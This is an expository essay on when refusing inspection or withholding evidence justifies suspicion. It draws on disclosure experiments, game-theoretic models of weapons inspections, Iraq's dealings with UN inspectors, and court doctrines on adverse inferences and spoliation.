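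Their companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), explains why they suspect filmgoers were fooled. The withheld films were bad, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100, and none scored as high as 67. On a ten-point scale, viewers rated them about half a point lower than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, as though they had expected better. The extra revenue was also smaller in foreign markets, where films often opened after the American reviews appeared.

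This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because studios choose which films to withhold and may choose the ones that will sell without reviews. Brown and colleagues warn that they can't show withholding caused the extra revenue, and they found no significant effect for films released from 2000 to 2005. Studios withheld about 6% of films in those years and 18% from 2006 to 2009. The economists attribute the increase to studios gradually noticing how little filmgoers minded.

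Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, sent 12,301 applications from invented graduates to real British employers. They avoided the problem of selection by randomly varying the degree class on the CV and leaving it off some CVs. British degree classes run from a first, through an upper second and a lower second, down to a third. Applicants who gave no class got significantly more positive responses than those who reported a third, and did about as well as those with a class in the middle of the range. Unravelling theory predicts instead that employers will treat a missing class as a third. Only applicants with a first did better than those who gave no class, and the evidence for that difference was weak. Inexperience is a weak explanation for these results, because recruiters read CVs for a living.

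### Whether this carries over to public accusations

In all these settings, secrecy helped at least those with something bad to hide, because observers suspected silence too little. But people may suspect an accused party's silence too much, and the experiments were designed in a way that would not have revealed this. The results therefore don't show that the public should be harder on governments and companies that refuse inspection.

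In the Harvard and Nottingham games, the theoretically correct guess about a silent sender was 1, the lowest guess allowed, so receivers could err only by being too trusting. The experimenters had also removed the costs and ignorance that give honest parties a reason to stay silent. Where those reasons exist, silence is less damning, and people can judge it too harshly. The Harvard receivers without feedback marked silent senders down by about three-quarters of a level, from 3 to 2.24, which was too little. Marking down a factory owner by the same amount for refusing a visit would be too harsh if that owner had always refused everybody.

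Attention probably matters too. Brown and colleagues suspect that many filmgoers don't know when a studio has withheld a film, and a busy recruiter can easily overlook something missing from a CV. Accusers, by contrast, make sure that people hear about a refusal. People can be suspicious of an absence when someone points it out. In a 2019 British survey cited by Montero and Sheth, 62% of respondents associated a business that displayed no hygiene rating with poor hygiene, while 17% thought that nobody had inspected it. The survey didn't check the hygiene of such businesses, so it doesn't show whether too many respondents were suspicious.

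*When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a public accusation. Receivers saw a public signal correlated with the sender's secret. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers guessed higher if the sender was silent. An accusation is an unfavourable signal, so it should have the reverse effect, making silence look worse and giving innocent parties more reason to open up. But Chen and Jin controlled how closely their signal tracked the truth, and nobody does that for accusations. If an accuser has invented the charge, a refusal will look worse for no good reason.

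Observers of a public accusation may also care how it turns out. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2024) reports an experiment in which people read incomplete information more or less sceptically depending on whether they wanted to learn the truth. An accused government's admirers may therefore excuse a refusal that would trouble a neutral observer.

Mistakes in either direction are likely to last. The Harvard receivers improved only when they learned the truth within moments of each guess. Inspectors did not see the remains of the Syrian reactor until nearly two decades after the bombing, and most refusals are never followed by evidence of that kind.

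Observers can be too suspicious, as American analysts were when they came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. But Iraq and Syria are famous partly because the truth came out, and two cases can't show which mistake is more common. Nobody appears to have checked a large set of public refusals against what the refusers had done, as Claesen and colleagues did for psychologists who withheld their data.

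For now, the premises of the unraveling argument are a better guide to how suspicious to be than any general rule. The argument is strongest when an owner won't let a trusted laboratory sample the outflow pipe at no cost and without entering the building, and much weaker when the owner won't let a competitor's engineers walk through the plant for a month.

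## Why a party with nothing to hide may refuse

The unraveling argument can fail for a weak country with enemies. If the country has no advanced weapons, an inspection will reveal this to its enemies.

Baliga and Sjöström modeled a country deciding whether to admit weapons inspectors. They assumed that inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so neither error nor expense can explain a refusal. In their model, the country may still keep inspectors out, whether or not it has weapons.

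### A country that fears both answers

In the model, a big power has advanced weapons and a small power starts without them. The small power's leader is probably normal but may be "crazy", meaning that he might share his weapons with terrorists. The big power may be a dove, which would rather not attack; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small power has weapons; or an opportunist, which attacks if the small power is unarmed but not if it is armed and has a normal leader. Neither side knows which type it is facing. Inspectors can find out whether the small power has weapons, but not what its leader would do with them.

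The two countries move in this order:

1. The big power sends a message, which commits it to nothing.
2. The small power decides whether to try to build weapons, and learns in private whether it has succeeded.
3. The small power decides whether to admit inspectors, who publish what they find.
4. The big power decides whether to attack.

Invented numbers can illustrate how an opportunist would reason. Suppose it gains 1 by attacking but loses 4 if the small power turns out to be armed. If it doesn't attack, it loses 1 when a normal leader has weapons and 6 when a crazy leader has them. One leader in ten is crazy. Crazy leaders always try to build weapons, normal leaders try two times in three, and 80% of attempts succeed.

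| What the opportunist knows | Result of attacking | Result of holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small power is unarmed | 1 | 0 | Attack |
| It is armed, and one such leader in ten is crazy | −3 | −1.5 | Hold back |
| It is armed and its leader is crazy | −3 | −6 | Attack |
| Nothing, so the chance that it is armed is 56% | −1.24 | −0.96 | Hold back |

An unarmed country is safer if it keeps inspectors out. An opportunistic enemy would attack if it knew the country was unarmed, but the risk of facing weapons deters it.

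Opportunists don't attack normal leaders who have weapons, which seems to give an armed country a good reason to admit inspectors. But Baliga and Sjöström argue that if countries never admit inspectors, an opportunist would suspect that a leader who did was crazy, because a crazy leader values his weapons more and so gains more from anything that might prevent an attack. Admitting inspectors could then provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. A North Korean vice foreign minister once expressed a similar fear to visiting American scientists. He told them that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons.

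There are three possible equilibria, meaning patterns that neither side can gain by departing from. In this one, armed and unarmed countries both always refuse inspectors, so a refusal is no evidence of whether a country is armed.

There is also an equilibrium with full disclosure. In one version, armed countries admit inspectors and unarmed countries don't, so a refusal proves that a country has no weapons, the reverse of what accusers usually infer. Unarmed countries are then exposed to attack by opportunists as well as hawks, and every small power tries to build weapons.

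In the third equilibrium, the big power's message affects what the small power does. Some opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power responds by trying to arm, and it admits inspectors only if it succeeds. Hawks and doves send a conciliatory message because they have already decided whether to attack and only want the small power to have fewer weapons. After that message, the small power keeps inspectors out and is less likely to try to arm. This equilibrium holds only if hawks are not too common compared with doves, since otherwise the conciliatory message wouldn't reassure the small power.

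Secrecy can benefit both sides by making the small power less likely to build weapons. If weapons are fairly expensive, but not so expensive that a normal leader would never try to build them, every type of big power prefers a world without inspections. However, secrecy can also lead to mistaken attacks on armed countries. In the example, an opportunist that gained 2 from attacking would attack when it knew nothing, but hold back if inspectors had shown that the small power was armed and its leader was probably normal. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it attacked a country it wrongly believed to be armed.

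### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council would lift sanctions only if Iraq cooperated with inspectors. The IAEA would oversee the end of the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, would deal with the rest.

Iraq declared only what it thought the UN already knew. When the inspections proved more thorough than Saddam had expected, he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that Iraq didn't document the destruction, so it later struggled to prove that the weapons were gone. Iraq also kept hiding documents, equipment and a biological weapons programme. Iraqi officials blocked several site visits, and in September 1991 they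 tried to stop inspectors from leaving a facility with papers about nuclear weapons work.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began telling inspectors what he knew. Iraq then led the UN to boxes of weapons documents on Kamil's chicken farm and admitted for the first time that it had put biological agents into weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on recordings of Saddam's meetings, quotes a 2004 review in which the CIA judged this a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. In 1995, however, the revelations persuaded Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception and confessed only when caught.

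UNSCOM then began investigating how Iraq had hidden so much, and asked to visit military facilities and Saddam's palaces. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, relented in November under threat of attack, and then changed its mind again. Shortly before the final break, Saddam told his advisers in a recorded meeting that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The inspectors left on 16 December, just ahead of American and British air strikes. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, like many accounts, says Iraq "kicked out" the inspectors, but it also gives this sequence of events. Iraq refused more clearly afterwards, when it wouldn't let inspectors return for almost four years.

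Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when war looked likely. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he had until then let his generals think he had "something in his hand". In December he told them Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and their morale collapsed. He also ordered them to cooperate completely with the inspectors, hoping that a clean report would end the sanctions. Iraq cooperated unevenly at first, but gradually accepted surveillance flights and private interviews with scientists. In March 2003 it started destroying missiles that the inspectors had judged to exceed the permitted range.

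The inspectors had completed 731 inspections at 411 sites when the UN withdrew them on 18 March, with their work unfinished. The invasion began two days later.

The Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of banned weapons and nothing of military significance, though it couldn't rule out that a few weapons remained. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq was therefore innocent only of the charge that it still had such weapons. It had lied to inspectors for years and breached its duties to the UN.

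### The inferences that failed

Iraq obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s, when it was hiding a biological weapons programme, and again in 1998, when it appears to have had nothing significant left. Its obstruction was therefore poor evidence of whether it still had weapons. Its missing records were also poor evidence, because Iraq had both hidden papers about its weapons and destroyed weapons without recording it.

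According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, officials hid documents about prisoners and human rights abuses, as well as illegal purchases of conventional arms. The army moved equipment to protect it from air strikes. Western intelligence services struggled to distinguish these activities from efforts to hide weapons of mass destruction.

President Bush later asked why Saddam would "subject himself to a war he will almost certainly lose" if he had no such weapons. The question makes sense only if Saddam expected that war and thought he could prevent it. According to his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, Saddam still believed a few weeks before the invasion that the United States would use only its air force. The question also leaves out how far Saddam had opened Iraq to inspection by then.

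Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, later called Iraq's admission of the inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). This was easier to see in hindsight, and Iraq might have let the inspectors in because it thought its weapons were well hidden. But anyone who had held four years of refusal against Iraq should have given it some credit for the months of access.

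American confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction also raised doubts within Saddam's government. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of Iraq's military industry, knew of no such weapons, but he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden some, because he couldn't see why Bush would make such stark threats without irrefutable information.

### Why Saddam kept inspectors out

After his capture, Saddam told the FBI that he had refused to let the inspectors return mainly because of Iran. He worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond, according to FBI notes quoted in The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study reporting that Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt in public because he thought doing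 so would embolden his enemies. Their model therefore fits this account best if Iran is the big power.

The FBI interviews also support a simpler explanation. Saddam said that inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do the most damage, according to UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009). A government with plenty of weapons could have the same worry about its bases and factories. Both explanations come from a prisoner accounting for his decisions after they had led to disaster, and deterring Iran is a flattering reason to give.

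*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing, and argues instead that he and his advisers stopped believing that compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. As early as August 1991 he complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He was still hiding a biological weapons programme, but his doubts about being rewarded later became well founded. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction, and the following year Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal.

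This account explains the refusals of 1998 to 2002 well. It would also explain why the factory owner might keep the gate shut if the villagers planned to close the factory whatever the samples showed. It explains Saddam's decision to readmit inspectors in November 2002 less well, as the chapter acknowledges.

Recordings from the time are better evidence than a prisoner's recollections, but they don't rule out a bluff. According to one of his former ministers, Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. The two explanations are also compatible, since Saddam could have thought that inspections would help Iran and do nothing to end the sanctions.

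Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, blame the war on America's uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, together with Iraq's inability to promise credibly that it would not build a nuclear bomb in secret. They accept that Saddam may have wanted to keep Iran guessing, but don't think this was the fundamental cause. After 11 September 2001, American leaders were less willing to accept even a small risk of a secret Iraqi bomb. Inspectors could have reported that Iraq had no bomb in March 2003 without settling whether it would try to build one later. On this view, more openness from Saddam might not have been enough, unless it had also convinced American leaders that they would detect any future programme in time.

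*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a strong country that wants to attack a weak one only if the weak one has a bomb or is close to having one, which is closer to how the United States saw Iraq. In the model, some weak countries would lose so much standing by admitting inspectors that they would rather be attacked. One possible outcome is that the weak country has no bomb and the strong country's spies correctly report this, but the weak country refuses inspection anyway and the strong country attacks because it can't be sure its spies are right. More accurate intelligence makes the strong country less inclined to attack, partly because a weak country that expects to be caught has less reason to build a bomb.

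### Other innocent reasons

Most refusals are not meant to deter an invasion. Companies have trade secrets, and armies want to hide where their equipment is and how well it works. These secrets can be worth protecting even from an honest inspector, who might be careless with notes or later work for a competitor.

A government may also object on principle to foreigners inspecting its territory. Iraq resisted long-term UN monitoring for two years, arguing that it violated Iraqi sovereignty. It accepted the monitoring in November 1993, hoping that this would bring an immediate end to sanctions. This shows that the objection was negotiable, but it doesn't prove that it was insincere, since people give up things they value to get things they want more.

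Some parties worry that one inspection will lead to more demands. If the factory owner lets in everyone who makes an accusation, people with no evidence will find it easy to make more. Saddam had a similar complaint in early 1995, when the inspectors returned to questions about missiles that he had considered settled. He said that if they closed a file and then started looking for its key, it had never been closed.

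A party may also distrust the inspectors, and Iraq had some reason to. In 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that American intelligence had used UN inspection teams as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Saddam feared that inspectors could reveal his location to American bombers. According to a former official quoted in *Regime Strategic Intent*, he barred them from a Ba'ath Party headquarters in late 1998 for this reason, and nothing was hidden there. Spying of this kind also gives any party that later refuses inspection a plausible excuse.

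### Testing an excuse

Guilty parties can give all these reasons too. One way to test a reason is to offer an inspection that removes it.

| Reason for refusing | Offer that would test it |
|---|---|
| The inspectors would see unrelated secrets | Managed access, with those secrets covered |
| The inspectors are biased or might spy | Equally capable inspectors whom both sides trust |
| The visit would set a precedent | A single visit, with a written agreement that it creates no duty to allow another |
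| The visit would disrupt work | Another date, or payment for the lost time |

Managed access is often the most useful offer because so many refusers cite secrets. The factory owner could cover the control panels, turn off the computer screens and remove the labels from drums of ingredients, then let the inspectors choose which drains to sample.

It is a good sign if the owner proposes such an arrangement before anyone else does. Rejecting one is a bad sign, but less so if the owner can point to a specific secret it would expose. Saddam's fear of being located was easier to accommodate than he made it seem. Once, when inspectors arrived at a presidential site, he left by the back gate. They could therefore inspect at least some sensitive sites without meeting him, though he may still have feared that they would plant listening devices.

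Distrust of one inspector is a weak reason for refusing all of them. The UN created a new inspection body in December 1999 to replace UNSCOM, but Iraq kept it out for nearly three years. Iraq's objection clearly went beyond UNSCOM, but it wasn't necessarily a pretext. Iraq could reasonably have feared that American spies would infiltrate the new body too.

A party with a genuine reason for refusing inspection should apply it to every inspector, as it would a genuine blanket policy. A government that cites sovereignty, for example, should also object to inspectors from friendly countries. A party can still justify treating inspectors differently if they pose different risks, as when an owner excludes only people who work for competitors.

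A reason for refusing is more credible if the party gave it before the allegation, as with a rule against visitors that is older than the alleged dumping. Private records from the time can also make a reason more credible. The recordings show that long before the 1998 refusal, Saddam doubted he would get anything in return for cooperating, but he gave the FBI his explanation about Iran only after he had lost the war.

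That timing is weaker evidence against the bluff than against most excuses. A government can't announce that it is refusing inspection to hide its lack of weapons, because the announcement would reveal that it has none. It also can't safely accept managed access or a different inspector if the inspection would settle whether it has weapons. An innocent country that is bluffing will therefore fail most of these tests and look much like a guilty one.

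## When courts hold missing evidence against the party that withheld it

A court usually has to decide a case on the evidence it has, even when it knows that one side is withholding more. It may then draw an adverse inference, a conclusion that the withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it.

### From a missing jewel to missing witnesses

The classic English example is *Armory v Delamirie*, which the King's Bench decided in 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, but the boy asked for his jewel back, and the apprentice returned an empty socket. When the boy sued, jewellers testified to the value of the finest stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to award that amount unless the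 goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was of lower quality.

The unraveling argument supports this instruction. A goldsmith with a mediocre stone could have saved money by producing it, so one who produced nothing probably had a fine one. But this assumes he still had the stone. If he had already sold it, he couldn't have produced it even if it was poor.

Later judges applied the same idea to documents. In *Gray v Haig and Son*, an English case from 1855, Gray had removed the account books after a dispute about the accounts began. The judge felt bound to believe that the books would have confirmed the evidence of a witness for the other side.

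Modern English judges are more cautious, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Zabihi v Janzemini & Ors* (2009) shows. Zabihi gave Janzemini four sets of jewellery to sell. Janzemini reported a theft, but years later he produced four sets and said they were Zabihi's. The trial judge found that they were not, and that Zabihi had fabricated a letter describing the originals. Zabihi's lawyer cited *Armory* and asked the court to presume that the missing jewellery was of the highest value.

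The Chancellor, the senior judge on the appeal, thought the presumption couldn't help because both men had given dishonest evidence, so the presumptions against them cancelled out. There was also no socket to limit the guesswork. He added that a judge who can't decide which side to believe may use the presumption to settle the doubt, but that it can't oblige a judge to accept evidence he disbelieves. Lord Justice Moore-Bick went further and thought that, unless the defendant had wilfully suppressed evidence, it was more logical to assume that missing goods were of average quality than that they were the best of their kind.

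The UK Supreme Court took a similarly practical view of missing witnesses in *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021). Efobi, who was black and of African origin, alleged racial discrimination after Royal Mail rejected his applications for many jobs. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected him. Lord Leggatt wrote that whether to draw an inference from their absence was a matter of "ordinary rationality". It depended on such things as whether the missing witnesses were available, what they could probably have said, and what other evidence there was.

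Leggatt also required Efobi's lawyers to specify the inferences they wanted. They proposed that the successful applicants were of a different race and that the recruiters had known Efobi's. The court saw no reason to infer either. Nobody expects an employer to call witnesses in case they remember something useful to the other side, and recruiters who sifted through thousands of applications might never have looked at the box giving his country of birth. Even together, the two inferences would not have made a case of discrimination. A court may conclude that missing evidence was unfavourable and still find the allegation unproven.

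### Why courts set conditions

Courts word their conditions differently, but before drawing an adverse inference they usually check that the evidence exists, that the party withholding it controls it, that it is relevant, that the party has no good reason to withhold it, and that the other side already has some case. An English rule quoted by 3willows excludes the inference if there is a credible reason for a witness's absence. 33 Bedford Row's *Inference from failing to call a witness (Collatory Case)* quotes a requirement that the party seeking the inference explain how other evidence justifies it.

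These conditions raise the likelihood ratio. Suppose the villagers sue the factory owner and ask for his pump records, which show when waste left the site. Some owners never kept such records, some left them with a contractor who won't release them, and some would reveal a secret process by producing them. Some innocent owners think the case against them is too weak to need an answer. The table shows how many of every 100 guilty and 100 innocent owners would produce nothing and meet the conditions so far.

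| What the court knows | Guilty owners | Innocent owners | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner produced nothing | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| The records also exist | 70 | 40 | 1.75 |
| The owner also controls them | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| No good reason excuses him | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| The villagers already have some case | 50 | 5 | 10 |

The second, third and fourth rows each remove ten or twenty owners from both groups, which raises the ratio because the innocent group was smaller to begin with. In the last row, by contrast, only five stubborn innocent owners still refuse. Innocent owners can ignore a rumour, but most will produce records that clear them once there is a serious case to answer.

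If the villagers' suspicion started at 20%, a missing record would raise it to 27% with none of these conditions met and to 71% with all of them met. A serious case should also raise the starting probability. If it started at 40%, the missing record would raise it to 87% with all the conditions met.

The table assumes that the records are relevant. If the villagers had asked for the canteen accounts instead, guilty owners would have had no more reason than innocent ones to hide them, and the ratio would be 1.

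An innocent party's refusal can still seem to meet all five conditions. A court can easily misjudge whether a reason for refusing is good, and some parties can't reveal their reasons. For example, an unarmed country that was bluffing about having weapons could appear to any court to meet all five.

### Inferring the worst and punishing the loss

Another reason courts hold missing evidence against a party is to keep that party from benefiting by hiding it. This purpose can justify a penalty even if nobody knows what the evidence would have shown. *Armory* mixes the two reasons. The finest stone that fits the socket may be a poor estimate of what the goldsmith took, but awarding its value ensures that he can't profit by hiding the real one.

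American federal courts separate these purposes in a rule on the spoliation of electronic information, meaning its destruction or the failure to preserve it. Grimm (2015) lists three findings a court must make before acting under the rule: the party should have preserved the information for litigation, it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced.

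The court's options depend on why the information is gone, according to the text and official commentary in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. If the loss has harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. For example, it might bar the careless party from using a document that the lost ones could have contradicted, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell a jury to presume so, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

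The rule's drafters reasoned that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably do so because it would hurt their case, which fits the likelihood ratio well. Losing evidence through carelessness doesn't support the same conclusion, because a careless company is as likely to lose helpful emails as damaging ones.

Not all American judges had accepted this. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, five federal appeals courts had allowed the inference for negligence in at least some circumstances. The new rule overturned those decisions for electronic information but did not change the law on physical evidence, so a careless party in those courts could still face the inference over a lost paper file but not over a lost email.

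A court that finds intent can also dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party that destroyed the evidence. Both are sanctions rather than inferences, because they end the dispute without anyone deciding what the evidence showed. The drafters advised against these sanctions when the lost information was unimportant or a milder remedy would be enough.

An inference can also be reasonable when a court can't impose a sanction. The rule doesn't cover information that a party lost before it had a duty to preserve it. If the factory owner burned his pump records just before that duty began, the rule wouldn't apply to him, but the villagers could still wonder why he did it.

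The rule also does not cover evidence that a party still has but won't produce. In those cases, American judges can give juries a more traditional instruction about missing evidence. Most refusals of inspection are closer to this kind of withholding than to spoliation, because the site is still there. The landscaping at Syria's military sites was more like spoliation, if its purpose was to hide something.

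These distinctions matter in a current copyright case against OpenAI. In July 2026 The New York Times, the New York Daily News and other publishers suing the company asked a federal court to sanction it. They accused it of destroying millions of chat histories and misrepresenting its ability to search its data for their articles, and they asked for special jury instructions and money, according to *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*, by Crane-Newman, who reports for the Daily News. OpenAI called the allegations false. In August it told the court that it had neither broken an order to preserve evidence nor misrepresented what it could search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). If the court found that OpenAI had lost the chats through carelessness, it could try to repair the harm, but it could not tell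 the jury to presume that the chats would have hurt OpenAI's case.

### Why criminal defendants may stay silent

An American jury may not treat a criminal defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. In a civil case, the jury may hold a party's silence against them. Since 1994, English courts have been able to draw an inference when a defendant relies in court on something he didn't mention to the police, but they can't convict on silence alone.

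Innocent people have many reasons to stay silent, which is one argument for protecting silence. A suspect may be frightened, ashamed of something else, or shielding a relative. Lawyers also advise many clients to say nothing, and silence reveals less as that advice becomes more routine. But silence can still be evidence, as it was in Kassin and Norwick's mock-theft experiment.

A better argument relies on the burden of proof and the harm done by mistakes. The prosecution has the police and powers of search, and a wrongful conviction can put an innocent person in prison for years. If a defendant's silence could make up for weak evidence, prosecutors could accuse people first and leave them to supply the evidence.

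The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected two centuries ago that the right to silence mostly serves the guilty, since innocent people want to speak. Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein replied in a 2000 paper that it also helps innocent people who speak. If silence counted against suspects, more of the guilty would invent stories, and juries would have more trouble believing true ones. This benefit depends on guilty suspects choosing silence over lying when silence is safe, and some will lie anyway.

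In civil cases, the two sides' interests are more evenly balanced, so wrongly rejecting a villager's claim can be as unjust as wrongly upholding it. If withholding evidence carried no risk, the owner could often win simply by being the only person with records.

The contrast between civil and criminal cases is less sharp in practice. A civil judgment can ruin someone, and a person who faces both kinds of case may fear that prosecutors will use what he says in the civil one. American civil courts can still count his silence against him. Companies have an even weaker claim to protection, because American law gives them no privilege against self-incrimination.

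### The Corfu Channel

When all the evidence lies inside another country, victims may be unable to get it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, faced this problem in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, which killed 44 people and injured 42 by Britain's count. Three weeks later British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield at the same spot.

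Britain first argued that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence. It then argued that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The court held that such a grave charge needed more certainty and concluded that it didn't know who had laid the mines. Finally, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

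The court first limited what it would infer from Albania's control of its waters. A state can't answer questions about an unlawful act on its territory simply by claiming it didn't know. But control alone doesn't prove that the state knew, and it doesn't shift the burden of proof.

Because a victim state often can't get direct proof from territory it doesn't control, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

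The court drew some of its inferences from Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire towards two British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested against the British minesweepers but not against the minefield, although laying mines there without its permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also didn't set up an inquiry into the explosions, as Greece immediately did.

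The court drew other inferences from an inspection. It sent naval experts to the Albanian coast, where they ran tests with Albanian officials present. On a moonless night, people at one lookout post could clearly see and hear a small, blacked-out motor ship. The experts also calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the minelaying ships within about 500 metres of the shore. They concluded that a normal lookout in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying. By eleven votes to five, the court held Albania responsible because it had known about the mines and failed to warn approaching ships.

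Judge Zoričić, one of the five, thought these inferences too weak. Albania's government was new and had no experience of diplomacy, so he could infer little from its odd behaviour. A government that knew nothing of the mines might have blundered in the same way, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to one. He also pointed out that nobody knew what the weather was when the mines were laid, and that nobody had proved there was a lookout at the one post from which the minelaying would certainly have been seen.

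Britain withheld evidence too. Albania claimed that the warships were not making an innocent passage, partly because they had orders to observe its coastal defences. A report by the commander of one destroyer referred to a set of orders called XCU, and the court asked for them. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about the orders.

The court drew no adverse inference from the refusal, writing that it could not draw conclusions "differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The evidence showed that the ships had sailed in line, with their guns unloaded and in their normal positions, and had not opened fire even after the explosions. By fourteen votes to two, the court found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

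This was reasonable but incomplete. Navies keep their orders secret whether or not the orders are improper, so the refusal was weak evidence of impropriety. There was also good independent evidence of what the ships had done, but the orders might have shown why they did it. The same commander had written that the ships made the most of their opportunity to study Albania's defences. The court thought that studying them was justified after the explosions, and it cited Britain's own description of the orders Britain wouldn't produce. The court could have said more plainly that the purpose of the voyage remained partly unverified.

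The court had little power to do more. *The Law and Practice of Fact-Finding before the International Court of Justice* (Devaney, 2014) criticises the court for relying largely on what states choose to submit, and recommends that it develop a power to compel disclosure.

Britain had tried to get the evidence by force, sweeping the channel in November 1946 against Albania's clearly expressed wishes. It later argued that it had needed to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, reasoning that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to the most powerful states. It treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions only as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. The court still relied on evidence of the minefield that the sweep had uncovered.

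### Files that Russia withheld

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the ICJ by shifting the burden of proof to a government that controls the evidence. In *Carter v. Russia* (2021), Alexander Litvinenko's widow sought to hold Russia responsible for his death in London in 2006. Two men, Lugovoy and Kovtun, had poisoned him with radioactive polonium. A British public inquiry found that they had been acting for someone else, according to *EIT* (2021), a summary by the Finnish Bar Association (Asianajajaliitto).

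Russia wouldn't give the court any files from its own investigation, despite repeated requests. It cited domestic regulations and said the investigation was still going on, as Strasbourg Observers (2021) recounts. The court held that this breached Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to help it examine a case.

The breach alone did not establish that Russia had killed Litvinenko. The court also had the British inquiry's findings, which it considered strong initial evidence that the two men were Russian agents. If they were, at least some of the relevant facts were known only to the Russian authorities, who had also refused to extradite the men. For these reasons, according to a passage quoted by Strasbourg Observers, the court shifted the burden of proof to Russia. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The long reach of the ECHR*, the court then drew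 inferences against Russia from the missing files, found that Russia had not rebutted the initial evidence, and held it responsible.

The ruling in *Carter* is compatible with *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ said only that control "by itself" doesn't shift the burden of proof. *Carter* also involved a detailed outside investigation, a refusal to extradite and a refusal to produce any files.

An earlier case suggests that the missing files were fairly weak evidence on their own. In *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013), relatives of Polish prisoners killed by the Soviet secret police at Katyń in 1940 complained about Russia's investigation of the massacre. Russia withheld the top-secret 2004 decision that closed the investigation, although the prisoners' deaths were by then an established historical fact. A government that keeps such files secret even when the main facts are known may do so out of habit.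 The conclusion in *Carter* therefore rests mostly on the British inquiry.

In *Janowiec*, the court also kept the breach separate from the original allegation. According to the American Society of International Law, it found that Russia had breached Article 38 by withholding the decision. But it held that it had no power to judge the investigation of deaths that predated the Convention, and it found that Russia had not treated the relatives inhumanly. The IAEA's board similarly limited its finding of non-compliance against Syria to specific breaches.

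### Arbitration and trade investigations

Companies and governments often take disputes to private arbitrators, who can order a party to produce documents but can't jail anyone for refusing. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitrators follow or use as a guide, let them infer that a document is unfavourable to a party that fails, without a satisfactory explanation, to produce it. They can do this only if the party ignored an order to produce the document or didn't object in time when the other side requested it.

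In 2006 the lawyer Jeremy Sharpe drew a fuller set of conditions from the decisions of international tribunals, especially the one that has handled claims between Iran and the United States since 1981:

- The party seeking the inference has produced all the supporting evidence it can.
- The other party has access to the missing evidence.
- The inference is reasonable, fits the known facts and relates to what the evidence would probably contain.
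- The party seeking the inference already has a case that calls for an answer.
- The other party knows, or should know, that it has to produce evidence in reply.

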